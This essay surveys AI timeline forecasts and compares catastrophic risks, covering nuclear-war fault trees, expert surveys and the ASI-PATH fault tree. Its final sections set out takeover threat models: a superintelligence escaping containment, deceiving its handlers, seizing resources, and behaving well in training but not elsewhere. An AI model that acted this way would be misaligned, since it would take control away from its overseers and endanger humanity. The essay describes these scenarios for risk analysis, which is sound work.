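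Some forecasters now update their predictions much more often. The panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with good forecasting records. It answers questions every month and revisited the timing of rapid AI progress in its April and May 2026 round. Frequent, short-range questions provide some of the feedback that the early polls lacked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, for example, found that the median forecasts for five tests of AI research ability were mostly accurate, though forecasting a test score a year ahead is much easier than forecasting when AGI will arrive.

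### The forecasts that can be scored

A forecast of a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022 implies a 90% chance that it would not arrive by then, so its absence in 2022 doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Most of the 10% dates in the table passed without human-level AI, as the respondents expected. The forecasts worth scoring are those that treated an event as likely by a date now past, and those about events that have since occurred.

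The oldest and clearest failure comes from Michie's poll, in which nearly a third of respondents wrongly expected human-level AI by 1992. The Oxford group did better on an easier question. A month before IBM's Watson computer beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, they gave it a median 64.5% chance of winning.

At AGI-09, the median forecast for when AI would be able to do third-grade schoolwork was 2030. Language models could do it, at least in writing, by the early 2020s. One respondent thought better language processing might be enough, without the intelligence of a third grader. This was a good point, because the early models that could answer such questions also made mistakes no child would make.

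The median forecast for AI passing the Turing test was 2040. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported controlled tests in which judges talked with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and had to pick the human. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. AI passed this version 15 years ahead of the median forecast. But the AGI-09 organizers had recommended the hour-long version to those who asked, and the 2025 result doesn't show whether AI can pass that harder test.

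The median date for AI producing research worthy of a Nobel Prize was 2045, with a 90% chance only by 2100. In *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, the Slashdot contributor destinyland counted seven respondents who expected it within 20 years. Those seven now look like the most accurate forecasters in the poll. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as their example of a problem that needs insight and whose solution nobody can date. They guessed from its age that it probably wouldn't be solved soon. An AI-assisted proof arrived in November 2026. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but proving the Riemann hypothesis is surely work of that quality. A stricter reader could still require a discovery in physics, chemistry or medicine, made with no human help.

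Some respondents thought AI might produce prize-winning science before it passed a full Turing test, and that forecast has also held up well. AI has now reached the top level of mathematics, while the hour-long Turing test remains unsettled.

Forecasts about method did worse. A strong majority at AGI-09 favored designs that combined several approaches. In the Müller and Bostrom survey, respondents could pick any number of approaches that might contribute most, and cognitive science came first with 48%. Neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Those three fairly describe how companies built the language models that followed. Whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software) has played no part in the progress so far. It got 46% from the AGI group and 0% from the most-cited authors.

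The AGI-09 respondents' doubts about spending $100 billion a year are harder to score. Technology companies now spend several times that amount each year on chips and data centers for AI. Most of it goes to large neural networks, and Baum and colleagues found that respondents were especially skeptical of concentrating funding on one approach like this. The spending has not failed the way Japan's Fifth Generation project did, and the fear that so much money would slow research looks mistaken.

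But nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the money. Companies spent these sums after neural networks had begun to work, so the results don't show what the same money would have achieved in 2009. The respondents who trusted in ideas from a few dedicated people can also point to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which eight researchers published in 2017. These respondents were probably right that AI needed new ideas, and probably underestimated what money could achieve once those ideas existed.

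By 2018 opinion had shifted. About half the people Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed thought unlimited computing power would at least double the pace of AI research. They may even have overcorrected. The computation used to train leading systems had been doubling every 3.5 months, and their combined forecast was a more than 75% chance that this trend would last another ten years. That would mean about 34 doublings, or a 20-billion-fold increase, which probably few of them had calculated.

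### The forecasts still open

Most forecasts of human-level AI itself have years to run, and they set very different bars.

| Poll | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GoodAI and SingularityNET, 2018 | Human-level AI | 37% of respondents said within ten years, so by 2028 |
| AGI-11, 2011 | AGI, as each respondent defined it | Nearly half said before 2030 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | AI as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 50% chance by 2035 |
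| Müller and Bostrom's AGI group, 2012 | A machine that can do most professions | 50% chance by 2040 |
| Machine learning researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | A substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 50% chance by 2050 |
| AI@50, 2006 | Simulation of every aspect of human intelligence | About four in five said after 2056 or never |

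Kruel's milestone is probably the closest to being met, because it allows for uneven ability and leaves out manual work and social skills. It may never be possible to score the AGI-11 forecast properly, since each of the 60 respondents could have used a different definition. People could keep disputing whether a machine has simulated "every aspect" of human intelligence for as long as they disagree about consciousness.

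In the Oxford survey, Sandberg and Bostrom also asked for milestones that would make people expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. One respondent's list included AI mathematicians as good as the best humans. If AI reached that level in 2026, this conditional forecast comes due in 2031. Another respondent named an AI that could do AI research at a human level.

The debate now centers on that second milestone. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. By the end of the year the group had pushed its dates back, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave its new date for superintelligence as 2034. In 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median date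 for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made a further small change in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), was much more dramatic. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, all its contributors expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main new evidence came from METR, an independent evaluator, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

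The group's forecast moved from 2027 to the 2030s and back in 19 months, so it has not found a reliable method. But forecasters ought to change their minds when evidence arrives, and this group publishes each change with its reasons. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He complains that much of the evidence had been available for months.

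If anything like this happens, all four groups in the Müller and Bostrom survey will have been too cautious. Suppose a machine that can do most professions arrives in 2028. A straight line between each group's 10% and 50% dates gives a rough estimate of the chance it assigned to arrival by then. The AGI group would have been slightly closer than the others at 23%, followed by the Greek researchers at 21%, the philosophers and theorists at 18%, and the most-cited authors at 16%.

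Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching the human level. The median answer was 15% in the AGI group, 10% among the philosophers and theorists, and 5% in the other two groups. Lifland and colleagues now think the corresponding steps in AI research and expert work could both happen within about a year, which would have surprised the respondents. This newer forecast is also unusually easy to check, but its main condition is that neither governments nor companies deliberately slow AI down. If either does, the events of 2027 won't show whether the forecast was right.

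## How small institutes ranked AI among other global catastrophic risks

Donors and governments that have to think about nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI need to know how these risks compare, and a date for AGI is of limited use for that. Several small groups tried to compare them from 2008 onward, and their rankings depended heavily on how severe a catastrophe they had in mind.

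### The 2008 Oxford survey

In July 2008 Bostrom's institute held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks and used an informal questionnaire to ask participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
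|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

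Respondents tied AI for first as a cause of extinction, but ranked it seventh out of eight as a cause of a million deaths. They seem to have considered an AI disaster nearly all or nothing, since they gave the same 5% probability to AI killing a billion people and to it causing extinction. They rated a natural pandemic six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but only a hundredth as likely to kill everyone.

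The total of 19% fits the rest of the table fairly well. Nuclear war already counts under "all wars", and if the other seven causes are independent, their extinction figures combine to about 16%. That leaves a few percentage points for risks not on the form, such as climate change, asteroids and totalitarian world government. Some respondents wrote these in, but the survey gives no figures for them.

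Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, which would push the medians up if some of those blanks meant zero. They also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to give something a higher total probability after seeing it split into parts. The worry about self-selection at AGI conferences applies here too, because the respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe. Even among such people, the range was wide. Members of Bostrom's institute wrote their estimates of the chance of extinction within a century on an office whiteboard, and the highest was 40%, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FHI*.

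### GCRI's model of accidental nuclear war

GCRI wanted to replace guesses like these with estimates that readers could examine step by step, and it began with nuclear war, where there was at least some data. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a fault tree for an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it thinks is a counterattack. The model leaves out deliberate first strikes and unauthorized launches.

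The tree follows the American warning system and assumes that Russia's works in much the same way. When a single sensor, such as a satellite that detects hot exhaust, picks up a possible missile, operators investigate. If a second type of sensor, such as radar, confirms the signal, they call a more serious conference. If they are highly confident that the threat is real, they brief the president, who has to decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles arrive. In calm times, an inadvertent war therefore requires a serious false alarm that reaches the president and leads to a decision to launch.

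During a crisis, even a single ordinary alarm that nobody explains in time can count as serious, because officers already expect an attack. A nuclear terrorist attack could also be a trigger if it looks like a strike by the other country. OR gates connect all these routes to the top event.

Alarms can happen many times a year, so the model uses rates for them. For each type of alarm it multiplies the yearly rate by the probability of every later condition, then adds up the results. Suppose there are two serious false alarms a year, each has a 5% chance of reaching the president, and a president who receives one has a 10% chance of launching. The rate of inadvertent war is then

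2 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.01 a year, or about one war a century.

Barrett and colleagues had real figures for some of the inputs. Between 1977 and 1983, the American system produced 43 to 255 ordinary alarms a year and zero or two serious ones. They based the frequency of crises on an estimate by Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, who counted one in 50 years (the Cuban Missile Crisis), or three on a looser definition. They assumed a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days.

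Nobody has ever launched in response to a false alarm, so Barrett and colleagues used a formula to estimate the probability of that step. The formula first treats every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the cases in which no launch followed. After *n* such cases, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). They knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, in 1995, when Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. One case gives an average launch probability of one in three, which reflects the lack of cases more than how presidents behave. Barrett and colleagues admit that the method's shortcomings may be most obvious in this estimate.

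Under the formula, halving the number of false alarms reduces the risk by less than half. With fewer past cases of the system catching false alarms, the model gives each one a higher chance of reaching the president.

They ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. The median probability of inadvertent war was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. If these rates held steady for a century, the chance of war would be 2% at the low end, about 60% at the median, and nearly 100% at the high end. The historical record does little to narrow this range, because 37 years without such a war rules out, with 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above 8%.

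About half of the mean risk came from crises, although under the model's assumptions the two countries are in crisis only about 0.16% of the time. An hour of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm. Barrett and colleagues thought that Hellman's crisis rate might be too high because it is based mostly on the Cold War. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 have since made a low rate harder to defend.

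The model was more useful for comparing precautions. Missiles from a submarine near the coast leave almost no time to check whether an alarm is false, so one option was for both countries to keep their submarines farther away. Another was for each to lower its alert level half the time without letting the other know when.

| Measure | Median yearly risk if one country acts | Median yearly risk if both act |
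|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Move submarines away | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Lower the alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Moving the submarines does better in both columns. An error in the assumed number of crises would change all of these figures, but probably not their order. Still, GCRI did not recommend either measure outright, because each might affect the chance of a deliberate war. For example, if one country learned to detect when the other's forces were off alert, it might be tempted to strike first.

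Three years later, Barrett and Baum published an AI fault tree that adopted this approach, including its gates, ranges of inputs and places to intervene. But there was no AI equivalent of the alarm counts from 1977 to 1983.

### Comparing actions instead of risks

The problem with the submarines is general, because a measure against one risk can make another better or worse. GCRI's answer was "integrated assessment", a single study of all the risks and all the options for reducing them. Baum (2015) announced it as the institute's new flagship project. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) still described it as a concept with some initial work done.

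Their main argument is that the biggest risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on. A large risk may be almost impossible to reduce, or very expensive to reduce, while a smaller one has a cheap fix. They therefore score an action by

cost-effectiveness = (probability of catastrophe without the action − probability with it) ÷ cost.

The full version multiplies this by the severity of the catastrophe. If severity is the same for every catastrophe, it doesn't affect the comparison, and the analyst doesn't have to put a value on the end of civilization. Baum and Barrett concede that severity varies.

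Choosing projects on a fixed budget is a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to find the most valuable combination that fits within a limit. Suppose a donor has $10 million. One project costs all of it and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. A second costs $6 million and lowers it by 0.35 points, and a third costs $4 million and lowers it by 0.25 points. Although the first project has the largest effect, the donor should fund the other two, which together lower the risk by 0.6 points.

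That sum assumes the effects simply add up, but many actions affect several risks. Food stockpiles and spare capacity in supply chains would help after a nuclear war, a pandemic or a solar storm. Clean energy and clean farming reduce several environmental risks at once. When one action helps against two risks, it matters less which of them is bigger, so the estimates of their size can be somewhat less precise.

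This helps much less with AI. A superintelligence might kill everyone however well people had prepared, so food stocks and sturdy power grids would not help against it. AI also involves the sharpest tradeoffs, because a superintelligence might prevent most other catastrophes if it were safe but would be a catastrophe itself if it were not. The sizes of the risks therefore matter most for AI, where they are hardest to estimate.

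Baum and Barrett contrast AI with asteroids, perhaps the best understood of the risks. Physicists understand how impacts work, astronomers have surveyed the solar system, and there is a long record of past impacts. One detailed study found that an asteroid 300 meters wide could cause a "cataclysmic" collision, whereas earlier studies had put the minimum at a kilometer. But the study defined "cataclysmic" by the energy released, and nobody knows what a collision that size would do to civilization. Baum and Barrett consider the aftermath the greatest uncertainty in the field.

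AI's ranking also depends on what happens after a catastrophe. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that killing everyone would be vastly worse than killing 99% of people, because it would also rule out all future generations. On that view, AI's first place for extinction risk in the Oxford survey matters far more than its seventh place for the risk of a million deaths. Baum and Barrett object that Parfit assumes the surviving 1% would recover. If civilization never recovered, the loss could be comparable to extinction, and nuclear war and pandemics would move back up the list.

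### The great downside dilemma

In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) considers technologies that could greatly improve human life if they work and end civilization if they don't. He compares the choice to Russian roulette for a million dollars. A healthy, comfortable person would refuse, but someone who is broke and ill with a disease they can't afford to treat might accept.

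People took one such gamble in 1945, when the first atomic test went ahead even though some of the physicists had worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it almost certainly would not, but wrote that more work on the subject was "highly desirable".

One of Baum's two future cases is cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. The particles fall out within about five to ten years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the work, temperatures would rise rapidly while people were struggling with the first disaster, which could turn a moderate catastrophe into a terminal one. Baum thinks it may be wiser to live through ordinary global warming, however painful, than to run this risk.

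His other case is AGI. He asks what to do if an AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else without it. If a successful AGI would remove the other threats, launching it gives humanity a 50% chance of survival, compared with 40% if it is never launched, so launching looks better if only survival counts.

But people could also wait to launch the AGI. Its risk comes all at once, while the other threats would presumably be spread over time. If the 60% risk from those threats builds up evenly over a century, humanity has about a 91% chance of getting through the first ten years. Suppose safety research in those years cuts the AGI's risk from 50% to 40%. The chance of survival is then 0.91 × 0.60, or about 55%, compared with 50% for launching at once. Baum leaves his question open and notes that nobody has to decide yet.

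His argument also gives people who worry about AI a reason to care about other risks. People in a world close to nuclear war or suffering badly from climate change would be more tempted to launch a dangerous AGI, so cutting emissions or poverty could lower the risk from AI as well. The argument holds only if the people who launch AGI are weighing humanity's prospects. A company racing its competitors might launch just as early in a peaceful, prosperous world.

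### Twelve risks and a range from zero

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organization concerned with global governance, attempted a full list of these risks in its February 2015 report, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*. Dennis Pamlin of the foundation and Stuart Armstrong, who had published work on AI predictions three years earlier, were its main authors. Baum helped develop the method for choosing the risks. Pamlin and Armstrong searched the academic literature, compared the results with the priorities of leading organizations, and held workshops with risk experts in Oxford and financial experts in London. They left out dangers that nobody can do anything about, such as nearby gamma-ray bursts.

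The full report, *Twelve risks that threaten human civilisation*, seeks to estimate two probabilities for each risk. The first is the probability of an "infinite impact", meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. The second is the probability of reaching the "infinite threshold", a lesser disaster that could set off a chain of events leading to an infinite impact. For some risks, the report uses two billion people dead or suffering as a rough guide to this threshold.

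| Risk | Reaching the threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | No estimate |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
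| Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% |
| Global system collapse | No estimate | No estimate |
| Bad global governance | No estimate | No estimate |

The figures cover 100 years, except those for climate change. AI is the only risk with a range, and the only one with the same figures in both columns. Pamlin and Armstrong thought that an extremely intelligent AI was more likely to cause extinction than a less severe catastrophe, much as the Oxford respondents had.

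The table's estimates of the chance that AI will permanently end civilization range from zero to 2,000 times the figure for nuclear war. That range is too wide to rank AI against the other risks, and Pamlin and Armstrong didn't claim to have done so. They called AI the risk "where least is known". The asteroid figures were calculated from good data, while the AI figures were "guesstimates by interested experts". They described all the numbers as placeholders until someone could improve them with expert elicitation, fault trees and simulations.

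Estimates differed even where the data were better. The foundation's 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe in a century works out to about 0.05% a year. GCRI's median estimate was roughly 18 times that, though it covered only wars between two countries that began by mistake. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because a mistaken launch might not lead to a catastrophe for civilization. It's hard to tell how much, because the foundation was collecting other people's estimates while GCRI was building its own.

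### Whether the numbers mean anything

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of catastrophe across 13 kinds of hazard. They graded the methods on how well they use evidence, how well they handle uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply them, and how useful the results are for decisions.

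| Method | Rigor | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgment | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Simple model from past data | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian network | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |

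About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or formal argument. A fault tree doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to supply the probabilities of its lowest-level events.

Estimates based on data sometimes disagreed too. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory experiments on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues also criticize Hellman, whose crisis rate GCRI used in its nuclear model, for openly choosing his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist.

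A subtler problem arises when an analyst multiplies medians from a survey. The group's median probability that superintelligence arrives, multiplied by its median probability that superintelligence would then cause extinction, can be very different from its median answer to a direct question about extinction from superintelligence. For example, three people might put the probability of arrival at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the probability of extinction after arrival at 2%, 50% and 90%, respectively. The medians multiply to 25%, but the three people's own answers to the direct question would be 1.8%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

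Beard and colleagues still want researchers to produce numerical estimates, because people have to set priorities somehow. They recommend wider use of structured elicitation, including the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasoning. They object most to researchers who keep citing poor estimates when better ones exist.

Baum replied to the review in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (2020), and he calls the review "excellent" in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of his reply. He adds that a probability is incomplete without the severity of the event. The Oxford survey illustrates this, since AI moved from seventh to joint first as the death toll rose. Baum also points out that more rigorous methods tend to be harder to use. In the table above, the two easiest methods, one person's judgment and a simple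 model, get the lowest marks for rigor, while adapting a scientific model gets a high mark for rigor and is the hardest to do. He concludes that much better estimates will need large investments, and that analysts should design them to help with actual decisions.

GCRI's nuclear estimates ranged over a factor of 350 but still gave a usable answer about submarines. This suggests that a small group should stop refining its numbers once the same action comes out ahead across the whole range, because a more precise probability won't change the decision.

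### The 2022 tournament and what followed

The biggest attempt to improve on the early surveys was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on ordinary short-range questions. They made forecasts alone, then debated in teams and revised their forecasts. The institute paid for good arguments as well as good forecasts.

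It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. These were the median forecasts for 2100, with specialists in each risk as the experts for that row:

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
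| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters thought AI was the most likely of these risks to cause extinction. The experts also thought AI was the most likely to cause a catastrophe, while the superforecasters ranked nuclear war first. The pattern from Oxford therefore partly held 14 years later under a much more careful method, though the probabilities were lower. The Oxford respondents had given AI a 5% chance of causing extinction, higher than even the AI experts did in 2022.

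Months of debate did little to narrow the two groups' disagreement about AI. The superforecasters had better general forecasting records, but the experts knew more about the subject, so it was hard to say whom to believe. Some of the short-range questions have since been resolved. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so that July, which showed that both groups had badly underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. But when the institute checked the early results in 2025, it found that people who feared AI more had not been noticeably better forecasters overall. A more accurate forecast about a mathematics contest is also only weak evidence that someone's extinction forecast is right.

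Since 2025, Baum has written articles on democracy, a subject that none of these tables could quantify. The Global Challenges Foundation had no estimate for bad governance, but it thought governance failures would make every other risk worse. Baum's articles fit both that view and integrated assessment. Governments make decisions on nuclear forces and emissions and can regulate AI, so better government could reduce all three risks, whichever is largest. He has also kept writing about AI, with commentaries in 2026. His own cost-effectiveness formula requires an estimate of how much a given effort to organize citizens lowers any of these risks, and at what cost, which would be much harder to work out.

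## ASI-PATH, the fault tree of superintelligence catastrophe

After modeling accidental nuclear war with a fault tree, Barrett and Baum drew one for artificial superintelligence and called it the Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model, or ASI-PATH. They put it online in 2016, and the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* printed it in 2017. The tree, which contains no probabilities, shows what would have to go wrong for a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe and which failures matter only in combination with others.

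### One scenario in five steps

Barrett and Baum model a single type of scenario:

1. Humans build a seed AI that can improve its own hardware or software.
2. The seed AI takes off, producing a series of more and more intelligent AIs.
3. The takeoff ends with one or more ASIs.
4. The ASIs gain decisive strategic advantage over humanity.
5. They use it to cause a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction.

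They chose this scenario because scholars and the public had already paid it a lot of attention, and they accept that AI could do great harm or good in other ways. They don't define a major global catastrophe, beyond assuming that a loss of human control is not one in itself. Defining one would require settling moral questions, such as how much future generations matter and whether an ASI could have moral value of its own. The answers would affect how bad an outcome is, but not the structure of the tree.

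The scenario requires an AI that improves itself. In a companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*, Barrett and Baum (2017) drew a simpler tree in which humans can also build an ASI directly, without a seed AI. ASI-PATH leaves this route out, though an ASI that a company built through ordinary engineering, with people doing the research at every stage, could be just as dangerous. A probability calculated from ASI-PATH would therefore cover only one route, and the total risk from ASI could be higher.

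### The six conditions

The top event is an ASI catastrophe. An AND gate connects it to two events, an ASI gaining decisive strategic advantage and that ASI acting unsafely. Each of these has its own AND gate with three conditions, so a catastrophe requires all six.

| Event | Condition | Why the condition might not hold |
|---|---|---|
| The ASI gains the advantage | A takeoff can produce superintelligence | Humans may be unable to build a good enough AI, or the AI may be unable to improve itself that far |
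| | Someone builds a seed AI | Nobody manages it, or people decide against it |
| | Containment fails | Something stops the takeoff, or stops the ASI from gaining the advantage |
| The ASI acts unsafely | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | The designers succeed |
| | The AI does not make its own goals safe | A very intelligent mind might become cooperative by itself |
| | Nothing deters the ASI | Another agent might convince it that an attack is against its interests |

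Unlike the other conditions, whether a takeoff can produce superintelligence is something no policy can change. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues had argued that it was far from certain that humans could ever build human-level AI, or that such an AI could build something much smarter. If a takeoff to superintelligence is impossible, the risk in this tree is zero regardless of safety measures.

The condition about an AI making its own goals safe comes from another dispute. Some writers had suggested that sufficiently intelligent minds would become altruistic, partly for game-theoretic reasons. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had argued that almost any simple goal could be dangerous. For example, an AI whose only goal was to play chess well might take over the world's resources to play it better.

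Deterrence may add little to the tree. Bostrom argued that nobody could deter an ASI with a decisive strategic advantage. This is nearly true by definition, because an agent strong enough to dominate the world has little to fear from retaliation. Another AI might be strong enough to deter it, but then it's doubtful that the first AI had a decisive advantage.

### The routes to a seed AI

The tree next divides "someone builds a seed AI" into the ways it could happen. Any one of them is enough:

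- **An AI of novel design**, meaning one that does not simply copy the human brain. It could be an AGI, including one that emerges from a network of simpler AIs. It could be a "self-improvement specialist", which is worse than humans at most things but very good at programming and AI research. It could also be neuromorphic, or partly modeled on the brain.
- **A whole brain emulation**, which requires three steps in a row. Someone has to scan a brain in enough detail, translate the scan into a digital description of its network of neurons, and run the description as a simulation.
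- **Anything else** that can start improving itself.

A brain emulation needs fewer theoretical breakthroughs than a new AI design, because its builders can copy a working mind without fully understanding it. The emulation could then improve itself by running on more or faster hardware, which a biological brain can't easily do. A neuromorphic AI might be riskier because it could have human ways of thinking without human motivations, so its goals would be harder to make safe.

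The self-improvement specialist now looks like the most farsighted entry. The 2026 forecasts of a "superhuman AI researcher" concern a very similar system, which would not have to match humans at anything else.

The date of the first seed AI also affects the risk, in two opposite ways. An early one would be built with more primitive programming tools and run on weaker hardware, so its takeoff would probably be slower and easier to contain. But its designers would have had less time to learn how to make it safe. A fault tree doesn't represent time, so it can't show this tradeoff directly. In the companion chapter, Barrett and Baum describe the risk as a race in which society has to develop safety measures before it develops ASI.

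A small example shows how timing affects the risk. Suppose ASI and adequate safety measures are each equally likely to arrive in the 2030s, 2040s or 2050s, independently of each other. If safety measures that arrive in the same decade as ASI count as in time, ASI comes too early in three of the nine combinations, or 33%. Shifting the safety measures a decade earlier cuts this to one in nine, or 11%, and delaying ASI by a decade has the same effect. To include timing in the model, an analyst would have to replace single probabilities with probabilities for each year.

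### Takeoff and containment

In this model, containment is any measure that stops an AI from gaining decisive strategic advantage. It includes takeoff limits, which keep a seed AI from becoming superintelligent, and superintelligence containment, which keeps an ASI from gaining that advantage.

Takeoff limits can fail in six ways, because each of three causes can produce either a hard or a soft takeoff:

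| Cause | Hard takeoff | Soft takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware quantity | Plenty of computers are already available, and the AI quickly spreads to them | The AI gradually acquires more computers |
| Hardware quality | The AI rapidly designs faster hardware | It does so gradually |
| Software quality | The AI rapidly writes smarter AI software | It does so gradually |

Barrett and Baum suggest that one of the six, a gradual takeoff through hardware gains, may be unlikely, because an AI that could get more hardware than its designers intended might be able to get most of the world's hardware at once. They still keep it in the tree, since an analyst can later give it a low probability.

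An artificial superintelligence (ASI) can be uncontained because its developers don't try to contain it, or because it escapes. Developers might not know how to contain an ASI, might think it pointless to try, or might want theirs to gain the advantage. If they do try, they could make design mistakes, or the ASI could deceive the people in charge of it.

Barrett and Baum make a slip in explaining how the two stages fit together. They first write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* if superintelligence containment fails, then restate this as the AI taking off *and* the resulting ASI being uncontained. If each safeguard independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 75% with "or" and 25% with "and". Their definitions require "and", because an ASI that remains contained has not gained the advantage, however fast it took off.

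### Thirty ways for goal safety to fail

Goal safety is the most detailed part of the tree, although Barrett and Baum called it exploratory and expected to change it. They found no consensus on what would make an ASI's goals safe, so they began with the approaches people were proposing.

One approach was to prove mathematically, before launch, that the safety measures in a seed AI were correct. For example, a proof might show that the AI would keep the same goals as it rewrote itself. This would not guarantee safety, because a proof can rest on a mistaken assumption. Waiting for a proof could also delay the launch, though that might be sensible when a mistake could end civilization.

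Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt preferred to shape the AI's goals through reward and punishment as it grew, much as parents raise a child. Developers could launch the AI earlier this way, which could matter in a race between projects, but the approach would work only in a soft takeoff because people need time to interact with the AI. Critics worried that an AI could behave well in training and give its designers false confidence about how it would behave elsewhere. Companies now train language models partly by rewarding the answers people prefer, which is closer to this approach than to mathematical proof.

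A third branch covers any other approach. Goal safety presumably fails only if all three approaches fail, since otherwise neglecting one would count as a failure even if another had worked.

Under each approach, the tree has the same five kinds of failure, joined by an OR gate:

- **No attempt:** nobody tries the approach.
- **Theory failure:** the idea itself is wrong, as when designers choose a goal that seems harmless and isn't.
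- **Implementation failure:** the idea is right, but a coding error or hardware fault spoils it.
- **Adversary failure:** someone interferes, such as a rogue member of the team, a competing project, a misguided authority or another AI.
- **Other failure:** anything else.

Each kind of failure can happen before or during takeoff. Three approaches, five kinds of failure and two stages give 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 bottom nodes.

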